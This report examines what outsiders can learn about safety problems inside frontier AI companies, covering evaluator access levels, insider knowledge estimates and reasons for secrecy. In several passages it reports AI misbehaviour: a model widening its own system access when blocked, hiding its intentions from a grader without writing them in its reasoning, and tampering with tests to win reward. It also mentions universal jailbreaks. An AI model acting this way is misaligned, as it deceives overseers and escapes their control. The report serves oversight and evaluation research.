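# What outsiders can learn about safety problems inside frontier AI companies: secrecy, access and independent evaluation

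## What insiders can see that outsiders cannot

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a company adjusts over months of training until the model can write, code and carry out tasks. Frontier companies are the few firms that train the most capable models, and the usual examples are Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Their models can cause harm in two broad ways. A user may get dangerous help from a model, such as help breaking into a computer network, or the model may do something its developers never wanted, such as cheating on a task and hiding it. Evidence of both builds up mostly inside the companies, which keep their weights, training data and most of their test records private. Insiders, meaning employees with access to unreleased models, internal data or plans, can therefore see much that outsiders cannot.

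### One model, from training to release

Claude Mythos Preview is an example of how much insiders can see. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, and published two long documents about it the same day. The *System Card* (2026) describes the model's abilities, the tests the company ran and the risks it found. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) is a risk report, which gives the company's argument about how dangerous the model is and why its safeguards are adequate.

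The public description of the training data is one sentence in the system card, which lists a proprietary mix of public web text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Staff with the right permissions can open the datasets.

In later stages of training, the model practises on tasks inside artificial environments, and a grader, often a program or another model, scores each attempt. This is called reinforcement learning, and the scores are the reward signal. A badly built environment can reward the wrong behaviour. If the grader checks only that some software passes its tests, for example, the model can get full marks by tampering with the tests, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic screens its environments before training. It reports that the screening caught numerous faults but missed some bad environments, and that it has not measured how effective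 the screening is. Monitoring of the practice runs then found episodes in which the model, when blocked, widened its own access to the system it was working in. Insiders have the environments, scores and transcripts, while outsiders have a few paragraphs, with footnotes marking where the company removed text to protect intellectual property.

While training a model, the company saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at particular moments. It also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which testers need to find out what the model could do for a weapon-maker, because the finished version would refuse. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that nearly all the severe incidents Anthropic describes involved earlier internal versions. The company has already reduced the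 problem in the final model, so someone who tests only that version cannot tell how bad the problem was before or how the company reduced it.

Insiders can also observe internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos Preview to review the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) for 24 hours before deploying it internally. Anthropic had not done this for any earlier model. It opened the model to wide internal use on February 24, six weeks before the public documents came out. According to *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the system card, the review missed the most concerning behaviours, which surfaced later in monitored internal use. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI now has a comparable alignment evaluation that can block internal use.

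Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for research, for training other models and for security work, sometimes with little human supervision. Use on that scale produces monitoring logs, incident reports, staff surveys, and arguments among colleagues about what an odd episode means. The public sees none of this unless the company writes it up. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts this with drug development, where a company must send trial protocols and results to the US regulator before and during testing. A public release at least lets users, journalists and rival researchers examine a model, but they have no comparable way to learn about internal use.

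The quiet period can last months for the major models, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that companies may have commercial reasons to keep some future systems in-house for as long as they are in use. Companies sometimes disclose findings sooner. In August 2026, OpenAI chose to tell the public, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that internal tests of the unreleased Astra could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, a conclusion it had reached only the night before.

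The release of Mythos Preview expanded access to the model only slightly. Because of its hacking skills, Anthropic offered it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work, so an ordinary researcher could read about it but not query it. Anthropic also redacted parts of the risk report. The company's technical employees could read the redacted passages, and it promised to share them with some external reviewers.

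At every stage, insiders can also see the company's plans, including what it will train next, how it will divide its computing power and when it intends to release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists what an auditor might ask for, and much of it has little to do with any single model, such as computing records, board minutes, escalation threads, decision logs and casual conversations with employees. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, find no standard procedure for reporting on models in internal use.

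### The kinds of outsider

The public can use the released product and read whatever the company publishes. Independent and academic researchers mostly have the same access, though they are more skilled at using it and can send queries in bulk through a paid API. Brundage and colleagues observe that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and products.

Contracted evaluators get more access. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, ran an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Each company supplied its most capable internal model, the model's raw chain of thought (the working text it writes before answering), and non-public information on how staff used and monitored AI, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). For a separate assessment, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated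 R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions.

Time is often the tighter limit. miclchen collected the testing dates in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, spent eight days on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. METR had four weeks between receiving its first GPT-5 checkpoint and the release, which is still a small part of the time a company spends with its own model.

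Government institutes have about the same level of access, sometimes higher. The two most important are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic and OpenAI gave both institutes non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. Charnock and colleagues report that government testers used these to find universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request, and that the companies then strengthened the filters. An outside tester who sees only that a request was blocked cannot tell whether the filter or the model blocked it.

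Official status does not guarantee access, though. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had previously worked together.

Employees of one AI company are outsiders to the others. An Anthropic engineer, for example, has no more right than a member of the public to see OpenAI's incident reports. METR's staff may well have had a broader view of how four rival companies monitored their internal models in early 2026 than any employee of those companies had.

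### Four kinds of access

What outsiders can learn depends more on their access than on who they are. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) took three categories of access from software security and added a fourth.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | A question it helps answer that the row above cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs, reads outputs | Does the model refuse a dangerous request in wording the company never reported testing? (Reading the company's documents would not show this.) |
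| Grey-box | Also some internals, such as word probabilities or the raw chain of thought | How close did the model come to complying with a request it refused? |
| White-box | Weights, internal activations, architecture | Did the model register that a grader was watching, without writing it down? |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, internal test results, incident records, staff | Did training reward this behaviour? |

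*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any auditor should at least be able to do black-box testing, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system. But the possible inputs are effectively endless, so although this testing can reveal failures, it cannot show that a system is free of them.

Suppose a model complies with a particular dangerous request once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing only refusals. If grey-box access lets the evaluator also read the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, the evaluator may need only a few queries to learn that a compliant opening is unlikely but possible. The estimate is rough, since a compliant first word does not always lead to a compliant answer, but it is much more informative than refusals alone.

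White-box access lets evaluators examine a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while it works. Researchers can train simple detectors to read certain concepts from them. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. A black-box tester can compare the answers a model gives to self-declared conservatives and liberals. A tester with white-box access can also check whether a detector can recover the user's politics from the activations. If it cannot, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to those politics. IST describes a training episode in which Mythos Preview reasoned internally about how to hide its actions from the grader but wrote none of that reasoning in its scratchpad, so an evaluator reading the full chain of thought would have found nothing wrong. Casper and colleagues concede that the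 detectors are imperfect, so a clean result is evidence that nothing is wrong but well short of proof.

Outside-the-box access appears last in the table, but it is a separate dimension. An evaluator who has the full weights but no records can find a bad behavior and have no idea which training environment produced it. Records alone are not enough either, because an evaluator needs access to the model to run any tests.

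Definitions of these access levels vary. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says white-box access typically excludes the training data, while the glossary in *Frontier AI Auditing* includes it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which is about investigating accidents, uses "grey-box" for access to a deployed system's logs and instructions but not the model's internals. A company's statement that it granted "white-box access" therefore tells readers little unless it lists what was included.

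### Partial insiders

Once access comes apart into items like these, the line between inside and outside starts to look like a convention. A job at a frontier company bundles together at least five sorts of thing:

- Artefacts: weights and checkpoints, training data, reward models, safety test results, user conversations, the codebase.
- Resources: computing power, generous usage limits, fewer safeguards in the way, internal research tools, help from the best unreleased models.
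- Information: training techniques, the roadmap, how leaders divide up staff and hardware, and some chance of noticing wrongdoing.
- Influence: a hearing from leadership, a say over training and release, permission to change the code or the data.
- Constraints: confidentiality agreements, shares in the company, friendships, and a sense of oneself as belonging to the place.

People can have different combinations of access, information, influence and financial stake in a company. Some employees, for example, own shares but never see a reward model. A partial insider is a non-employee who has some, but not all, of an employee's access, information or influence. METR's staff fit that description, as do embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for a period without joining it.

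Companies chose to combine insiders' access with influence over decisions and a financial stake, and they could separate them. An outside researcher could get checkpoints without a vote on release dates, or incident reports without shares. The best reason to try this is that someone with an employee's view and no stake in the company's fortunes is in a better position to criticise it. The separation is never perfect, because a researcher with this access still depends on the company's goodwill. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims when they were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment, and that its need for good working relationships shaped its judgement calls.

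Giving outsiders only part of the access that employees have also makes security harder. A company that admits only employees has one boundary to guard, and each new category of visitor adds another. The problem is familiar, since many secure systems already sort users into several classes, and frontier companies appear to restrict what different employees can see. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may even be the greater leak risk, because rival companies regularly recruit them. Partial access is therefore workable, but most of the burden falls on the company while much of the benefit goes to other people.

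### When the better-informed party makes the safety claim

An information asymmetry exists when one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other does not know and cannot easily find out. Most commerce involves some asymmetry. It becomes a serious problem when the party with the facts also vouches for the product, because the other party then has no independent way to check the assurance.

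Anthropic judges the risk of Mythos Preview causing serious harm on its own initiative to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". This judgement depends on environment checks, training monitors and internal logs that very few outsiders can examine. Anthropic also volunteers that it found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, which counts in its favour, but a reader cannot tell whether the list is complete. Brundage and colleagues say more generally that public documents rarely show the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or held back a bad result.

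This can go wrong even when insiders are honest. Staff who work closely together can talk themselves out of their doubts, and the people who judge whether a model is safe enough work for a firm that wants to release it. The gap between what insiders and outsiders know also distorts competition. Suppose one company spends heavily on safety and another spends little, and both announce that their risks are low. Customers who cannot tell which claim is true will not pay extra for the safer product, so the careful company spends money its rival saves. Economists call this adverse selection, and Brundage and colleagues expect it in frontier AI markets that lack credible outside checks.

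Companies have reason to be candid, because later events can contradict their published claims. That check works slowly, and it may barely work for a model that is never released. How much this weakness matters depends on how much more insiders know than outsiders.

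## Estimates of how much more insiders know

Nobody has measured how much more insiders know than outsiders. The evidence is testimony, mostly blog posts and forum replies from people who know the frontier companies well. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, gave a numerical estimate in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (May 2026). He guesses that a job at a frontier company would currently tell him about as much as a crystal ball that sees 2.5 months into the future.

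### The crystal ball

Shlegeris's median guess is that the private information he would normally get by joining a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic would be as valuable to him as learning now everything he would otherwise know 2.5 months from now. This estimate counts only the value of learning things that help AI go well.

Shlegeris judges an employee's private information to be worth about as much as a crystal ball that shows the news about eleven weeks early. This doesn't mean that the public learns everything insiders know after about eleven weeks. Some private information reaches him late, and some never reaches him. The crystal ball would also show him news from every other company, which an employee has to wait for like anyone else.

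The 2.5-month figure is also specific to him, because he talks to company researchers all the time, hears the rumours, and occasionally hears things that sound like leaks of important secrets. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), by his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, gives an idea of how much such people know. Greenblatt wrote it just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but he already had the model's name, a guess at the computing power behind it, and the view that it would be substantially more expensive to run. Someone who only reads system cards would presumably need to see more than 2.5 months ahead to match what insiders know.

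Shlegeris is not very sure of his answer. It is close to the median view of the company staff he has asked, but he doesn't say how many he asked, and he would like someone to do a proper survey. He also leaves out the other advantages of the job, such as using the newest models for research. His figure is decent evidence that some informed people, inside and outside the companies, think the gap is worth months rather than years, but weak evidence that they are right, because outsiders cannot see what they are missing and insiders can see only their own company.

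### What the private information consists of

Shlegeris thinks the most valuable private information is about safety work, meaning how companies train current models to behave, what goes wrong, and how staff fix it. His main example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Outsiders know very little about how frontier companies carry it out, or how they combine it with the reinforcement learning that makes models more capable. Those details could matter a good deal for judging the risk of scheming, in which a model appears to cooperate while secretly pursuing its own aims.

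One reply to the post objects that character training is already fairly open, since OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave, and Anthropic has written about its models' characters and helped with an open implementation. A published specification shows what character the company wanted, and an open implementation shows one way to train for it, but outsiders still can't learn from either what the company did to the model people are using.

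In his post, Greenblatt put the chance that the best internal models of April 2026 were scheming against their developer in a moderately coherent way at perhaps 0.5 per cent. He added that he could probably lower the figure if he knew more about how the company had trained and tested them. He was also unsure of more basic facts, such as whether most people at Google DeepMind were doing their work with Anthropic's models.

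Shlegeris puts company conduct in the same top category. He would like to know how people inside react to evidence of misalignment and whether they would decide well under pressure. None of this is exactly secret, but it is hard to judge from outside, and what someone learns about one company may not hold for another. David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI is an example. He led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major launches, so anyone could read his work. His opinion that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", and that the root of the problem is culture, became public when he quit. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes the statement in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* and argues that attentive readers could already have seen the problem in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which Robinson led.

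Shlegeris has only conflicting anecdotes about how much this private information changes the views of people who learn it. Some employees he knows have moderately changed their views on misalignment risk because of what they learned inside their companies. Other company researchers tell him the private information did not change their views that much.

Shlegeris ranks knowledge of what models can do second. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after finishing its pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. He would have liked to know during those months how much more intelligent the model was than people might have expected. OpenAI also kept o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for about ten months. He counts from November 2023, when the project already existed under the name Q*, to the release in September 2024.

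He thinks such long silences have become rare, because competition pushes companies to release models soon after training and testing them. Even for the restricted Mythos Preview, the test results came out about a month after internal deployment by his count, or six weeks by Anthropic's own dates. Events since May fit this part of his argument less well. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, one of the unreleased models that METR examined at Anthropic had finished training in July 2026. By the time METR published in early November, Anthropic had had that model for at least three months.

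Algorithms and model designs come last, which may surprise readers who think of these as the companies' crown jewels. Shlegeris does not believe there is much "secret sauce", and he doubts that most of what exists matters for safety. As far as he can tell, none of the publicly known design changes since GPT-1, OpenAI's first model of this type, is important for understanding alignment. He allows some exceptions:

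- Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how best to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training data, before DeepMind published them. Knowing them would have helped outsiders predict progress.
- OpenAI staff learned well ahead of others that scaling up reinforcement learning on long, multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains in ability.
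- OpenAI was at first secretive about training models to reason in a chain of thought, which has since become very important for both capabilities and safety.

Outsiders now know most of what matters for safety about all of these. Shlegeris still wants a fuller account of how companies train their best reasoning models. Rewarding a model for how its final answer looks may also change how it writes its chain of thought, which would make the chain of thought a poorer guide to what the model is doing.

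Much of his case for a modest gap is based on open-weight models, which anyone can download and study. Their developers have less computing power and worse data, but in his view their models are not far behind the closed ones. If the companies with closed models had large hidden advantages, their lead should be larger. Outsiders can also learn a lot about training methods from open-weight models, although the developers keep some things private, such as the mix of data.

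Forum readers disputed this argument more than any other. Developers often train open models partly on the outputs of closed ones, which is known as distillation, and Shlegeris concedes that this makes the algorithms behind open models look better than they are. Another commenter argues that the real gap is wider than test scores suggest, because open developers concentrate on coding and agent tasks and have less reason to keep test questions out of their training data. This argument rests partly on a paper that is several years old. The commenter still agrees with Shlegeris that the closed companies have few secrets and lead mainly because of computing power. A further commenter believes that companies have kept many trade secrets from public researchers and cannot reconcile this with a small gap. This commenter suggests that distillation may explain more than Shlegeris allows, or that the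 secrets may be real but not matter much.

### Why the gap may grow

Shlegeris expects the insiders' advantage to shrink in the near future. OpenAI's lead after ChatGPT has narrowed considerably, and he doubts the company could now hold back a leading model for seven months. He expects the advantage to grow if one company pulls well ahead, for example because its models are speeding up its research. A company confident of its lead has less reason to release anything, so the gap between the models its staff use and those the public can buy would widen.

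Frequent releases might not help outsiders much either. Companies increasingly sell finished applications, such as research assistants and coding agents, because these earn higher margins than plain access to a model. Users of these products can't be sure what the underlying model is doing, so they learn less about it.

The same lag also makes outsiders underestimate ability by more when progress is faster. Suppose some measure of ability, such as the length of task a model can complete, doubles every d months. An observer L months behind will then underestimate it by a factor of 2^(L/d). With a lag of 2.5 months and a doubling time of seven months, the factor is about 1.3. The table gives other cases, including a seven-month lag like the one before GPT-4's release.

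| Doubling time | Underestimate after a 2.5-month lag | Underestimate after a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 2 months | 2.4 times | 11 times |

With a 2.5-month lag, someone who believes that the best models can handle ten-hour tasks would be underestimating them by about three hours in the slowest case and fourteen in the fastest. These figures are only illustrative, because Shlegeris's number is not the simple delay assumed here and the doubling times are examples rather than forecasts. But they support his warning that a month of information is not a fixed quantity.

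Shlegeris is most worried about an intelligence explosion, when AI systems do much of the research on their successors and progress becomes extremely fast. Releases might then slow and gossip might dwindle just as information became most valuable. A two-month delay in getting information could make much of an outsider's research irrelevant, and the public might weigh in only after a company had made irreversible decisions. Regulation and pressure from employees could instead lead companies to disclose more, especially after a visible accident. Shlegeris mentions California's requirement that companies report every three months on the risks of internal use. If AI abilities doubled every two months, they would nearly triple between reports.

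For now, he thinks he learns enough as an outsider to make reasonable decisions.

### Whether outside safety research still works

Some people in the field are more pessimistic. Well before Shlegeris gave his estimate, people on AI safety forums were asking whether secrecy had already made independent research ineffective. The pessimists argue that outsiders study outdated models, so their results may not carry over to larger models or new designs. They worry most about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, because even a fairly small change in design can make a model easier or harder to interpret. They also suspect that outsiders waste time on problems that companies have already solved without telling anyone.

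The second complaint becomes more serious as safety work moves into the companies, a shift that Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes. Less than a decade ago, a university lab could train a language model on a handful of graphics processors, and much of the basic theory of machine learning came out of universities. Today the companies build the leading models in private and increasingly do the safety research too. An academic who wants to know whether someone has already tried a method may find no paper on it and nobody free to answer.

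Two of the replies to Shlegeris suggest that his comparison understates what insiders gain. One says that reading every internal document would be worth less than being able to run one's own experiments or question the people who ran earlier ones, neither of which a crystal ball allows. The other says that people inside a company work on ideas years before the company knows whether they will succeed. Many of these ideas fail, but the commenter finds them a far better guide to the future than anything researchers post on social media. If that is right, employees have a head start of years on some questions, though an unreliable one.

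The optimists reply that a lot of useful research does not need the latest model. For example, researchers can use a toy model that anyone can train to study how a network stores more concepts than it seems to have room for, and they expect at least some of the lessons to hold for large models. Shlegeris similarly says that most of what people know about misalignment risk does not depend on the details of training.

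Both sides are probably right about different research. People outside a company are badly placed to learn whether its character training makes its models less likely to scheme. They are at much less of a disadvantage when looking for general ways to detect deception, because open-weight models are good enough to start on. Outsiders also have advantages in work that checks or criticises. They can compare several companies, they can usually publish without an employer's approval, and a sceptical government or public has more reason to believe them. The government institutes' jailbreak testing was useful work of this kind, although it depended on special access.

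### What insiders miss

Companies divide up sensitive information internally, so a new employee does not learn everything. Shlegeris estimates that taking a technical job closes more than half of the gap in knowledge between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive. By that estimate, many people the public would call insiders still lack a substantial part of what the chief executive knows.

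Insiders know even less about rival companies. Some companies are good at tracking rumours about their competitors, and Shlegeris says he often gets great gossip about one company from friends at another. But he has also heard that when OpenAI was keeping its work on reasoning models quiet, its staff wrongly assumed that the other companies already knew about it.

Insiders can also misjudge their own products and those of competitors. The reaction to ChatGPT seems to have surprised everyone, including the people who built it. DeepSeek V3, an open-weight Chinese model, was much better than most people had expected, including employees of American AI companies. Access to a model, its logs and its test scores does not guarantee that insiders will predict what happens when millions of people use it, or what a competitor can do with fewer resources.

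Privileged access may even make people worse at learning. A commenter on the post suggests that employees who are sure their company holds the secret to some capability may ignore outside research on it, much as established firms dismissed start-ups that later overtook them. Daniel Ellsberg, the defence analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, similarly said that officials with high security clearances gradually stop listening to anyone without one.

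Motivated reasoning may also distort insiders' views. Greenblatt suspects, though he calls this speculative, that AI companies overall are too optimistic about how well they have aligned their current models in everyday use, while the teams who do that work have a mostly reasonable view. He thinks this is especially true of Anthropic, partly because its models come across as sympathetic characters and partly because staff want to believe the company is doing well. If he is right, the teams' accurate assessment isn't reaching the rest of the company. Mowshowitz's impression from his own conversations is harsher. He rates Anthropic's safety culture above that of other companies, but says he keeps meeting staff who think all the problems are ordinary ones and that the company will muddle through because it executes better than its competitors.

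These are outsiders' opinions of insiders, and employees might well say the critics lack the facts. Still, the pattern fits Anthropic's failure to catch Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviours in its own review.

### How outsiders reacted in November 2026

The pace of AI research inside the companies has since provided a rough test of how well outsiders can guess. In April, Greenblatt estimated that AI tools made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast. He thought the tools made overall AI progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because progress also depends on things other than engineering. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year earlier and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, since they were made half a year apart and METR's figure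 includes causes other than AI. But many outsiders had not expected the result, and Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it surprised METR's own team too.

Some of those who then changed their forecasts were very well connected. Mowshowitz's *AI #194* names two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Paul Christiano. Kokotajlo's baseline scenario now has an intelligence explosion in 2027, and Christiano speaks of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". If one report can change the forecasts of people like these so much, the gap on this question was probably larger than suggested by Shlegeris's modest figure, which he does not appear to have revised.

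Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that most research happens inside the frontier companies, which makes it hard for external observers and policymakers to get a strong sense of the rate of progress. His statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Mowshowitz, by contrast, found little in METR's report to surprise him. Insiders had been saying loudly for months that progress was speeding up, and six weeks before the report, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. He had already taken those statements into account. He argues that anyone who had to revise their forecast sharply had made a mistake earlier by not believing people who were in a position to know.

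He has a point, but the doubters had reason to hesitate. A company about to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was that month, benefits when people believe its technology is advancing quickly, and outsiders had no way to check whether it was. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave them a conclusion from someone other than the company, but without most of the reasons for it, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative before publication.

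## Why companies withhold safety-relevant information

A company that redacts a report, as Anthropic did with METR's, may have several reasons at once, and it does not always say which ones apply. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked what 13 AI developers disclose about their main models against a list of 100 items. Anthropic gave the same one-sentence answer for 27 items, that the information was proprietary. Google declined to disclose 30 but gave different reasons for different items, which makes its reasons easier to judge.

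A company's reason for withholding information matters because different reasons justify different amounts of secrecy. A fact may be unsafe to publish but safe to show to an outside evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement and has no competing product.

| Reason | Safety facts it covers | Justifies secrecy from the public? | From a bound evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Training methods, graders, data, computing power | Often, for a time | Rarely |
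| Speeding up rivals | Safety research that also makes models more capable | Sometimes | No |
| Theft and misuse | Weights, working jailbreaks, details of dangerous abilities | Yes, for the details | Only for what the evaluator cannot keep safe |
| Customer privacy | Conversations, logs that identify users | Yes, for raw records | Partly |
| Legal privilege | Lawyers' advice about an incident | Yes, for the advice | Yes, for the advice |
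| Reputation | Bad test results, unsolved problems | No | No |

### Testing the reasons

Google argues that one computing figure reveals little by itself, but that a rival who also knew the model's size, design and rough mix of data could work out much of Google's approach. This is a fair reason not to publish the figures, but a weak one for withholding them from an evaluator who is bound by confidentiality and has no model to improve. It hardly applies to test results or incident reports.

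Companies have further reasons to withhold information about their training data. Google says that people who knew its sources could plant harmful text in them. Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. A company that lists its sources may give evidence to the people suing it. This legal risk explains the secrecy but doesn't justify it, since the copyright claims may be valid.

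Companies can also have a public-spirited reason to withhold safety research that would speed up rivals. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum essay based partly on conversations with current and former employees, gives the example of interpretability work that also shows how to make a model more efficient. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a safety technique and then made chatbots commercially successful. A company might reasonably withhold such a finding to avoid accelerating the whole field, but if it uses the finding in its own models, the secrecy mostly protects its lead.

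Companies have good reason to guard their weights closely, because theft is a real danger. AI Frontiers reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and learned how its researchers design models, and that in July 2025 a US government staffer accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. But an evaluator can often work on the company's own machines without taking a copy of the weights. To prevent misuse, companies can also withhold the prompts that broke a model's safeguards, but the public needs to know that testers broke the safeguards, how hard it was and whether the company has fixed the problem. Even security measures can be partly public. Eight of the 13 developers disclose how they protect their weights, including Anthropic and Google, which both cite security as a reason for withholding other things.

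Companies have good reason not to publish customers' conversations, because people tell chatbots about their health, their work and their families. But privacy is a poor reason to withhold the overall patterns in those conversations. Anthropic, for example, has published findings from one million consumer conversations. An evaluator investigating an incident may need individual logs, but the company can usually remove names before sharing them.

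Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and its lawyers. In US law it does not cover the underlying facts, so a company can withhold its lawyers' memo about an incident but cannot make the incident itself privileged by telling them about it. Privilege can justify secrecy even from an evaluator bound to confidentiality, because a company that voluntarily shows legal advice to an outsider may lose the protection in court. But a company can also run its safety investigations through its lawyers, which may let it withhold its frankest account of a failure from evaluators.

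Protecting its reputation is a company's weakest justification for secrecy. A company can fairly take a few weeks to check an alarming early result, but it should not hide a confirmed one to avoid embarrassment. It is unclear how often companies do this. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, met resistance on several projects when he tried to publish work that drew attention to existential risk. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, says that most of the company's research on such risks is published, but that he may be unusually good at ignoring pressure. A former OpenAI policy researcher found it much harder to publish work that described a problem without offering a solution. Former Google DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than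 rival ones. It had also introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.

The essay suggests that a company might hide an effective safety method because it is too expensive to use. Publishing the method would invite people to ask why the company had not adopted it. This is speculation, and according to the essay, more ordinary explanations probably account for most unpublished safety work. Writing a good paper takes time, and staff under pressure to ship the next model may never get round to it.

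### Facts that rivals and evaluators both want

Some facts needed to judge risk are also valuable to competitors. The clearest example is whether a company applied training pressure to its model's written reasoning.

Evaluators read a model's chain of thought to learn how it arrived at an action. This works only if training gave the model no incentive to make the text look good. Suppose a company trains a model on coding tasks, and the grader lowers the score whenever the reasoning mentions tampering with the tests. The model can score better by no longer tampering, or by tampering without mentioning it. In the second case, the chain of thought looks cleaner but is worse evidence of how the model acted. The pressure can also be indirect, and Shlegeris worries that training on final answers will spill over into the reasoning. The companies know about the problem, and OpenAI published a warning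 about it.

To decide how far to trust a model's reasoning, an evaluator would want to know:

- which graders could read the chain of thought, and what they rewarded
- how many training episodes this affected, and at what stage
- whether the model also learned from reasoning written by an earlier model that had been under the same pressure.

A rival would like much of the same information, because it describes how the company designs its rewards and which tasks it trains on.

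A company could publish a finding without revealing the methods behind it. A statement that graders saw the reasoning in, say, 2 per cent of episodes would be of little use to a competitor, and it would help outsiders a good deal if they could believe it. But the public could not check the statement, because the proof is in the grading code and training logs that the company wants to protect. An evaluator bound by confidentiality could read the code and confirm the statement, provided its contract allows it to publish its conclusion.

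### Why silence does not expose the worst companies

In theory, companies might disclose information without being forced to. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that a seller who can prove any true claim about a product at no cost will end up revealing everything.

Suppose each company has a safety score that is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. Each company knows its own score and can prove it for free, and customers pay a price equal to the score they expect. If no company disclosed its score, customers would assume the average, 0.5, so every company above 0.5 would gain by disclosing. The silent companies would then average 0.25, so those above 0.25 would disclose too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain by disclosing. Customers can then assume that any silent company has the lowest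 score.

Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure in 1983. The cost, c, can include whatever a company loses when rivals learn from what it reveals. Let t be the score below which companies stay silent. Silent companies average t/2, so that is what customers pay them. A company with a score of exactly t does equally well either way:

t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

With c = 0.2, companies with safety below 0.4 stay silent, and customers value each of them at 0.2. A company at 0.39 is almost twice as safe as customers think, but disclosing would leave it with only 0.19. Customers value a company at 0.05 at four times its actual safety. In this model, customers still treat silence as a bad sign, but they can no longer tell a fairly careful company with secrets to protect from a reckless one. Once c reaches 0.5, no company gains by disclosing.

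Later theory suggests that a cost does not always have this effect. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves that full disclosure remains possible as long as no company's cost exceeds the value of what it would reveal. In the example, companies scoring below 0.2 don't meet that condition. If each company's cost were half its score, full disclosure would be possible, but so would partial silence. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) finds that when investors read disclosures imperfectly, every company still discloses if the cost is small enough. Widespread silence therefore suggests that the costs are large or that one of the model's other assumptions is wrong.

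Companies may disclose even bad results if buyers would otherwise assume the worst, a process called unravelling, but several of the conditions it requires are missing for AI companies. One is that outsiders know the company holds the evidence. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes a common result in research on disclosure, that unravelling fails when outsiders are unsure how much evidence a seller has and the seller cannot prove that it has none. Outsiders faced this uncertainty with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model weeks before publishing its safety results, and Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* says that in the meantime it was unclear whether the company had done any safety testing. Customers could not tell whether the results were bad, late or nonexistent. A company can even benefit from not running a test, because it then has no results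 to hide.

Disclosures also have to be verifiable, and most are not. Of the 13 developers, only IBM published a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce, and none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

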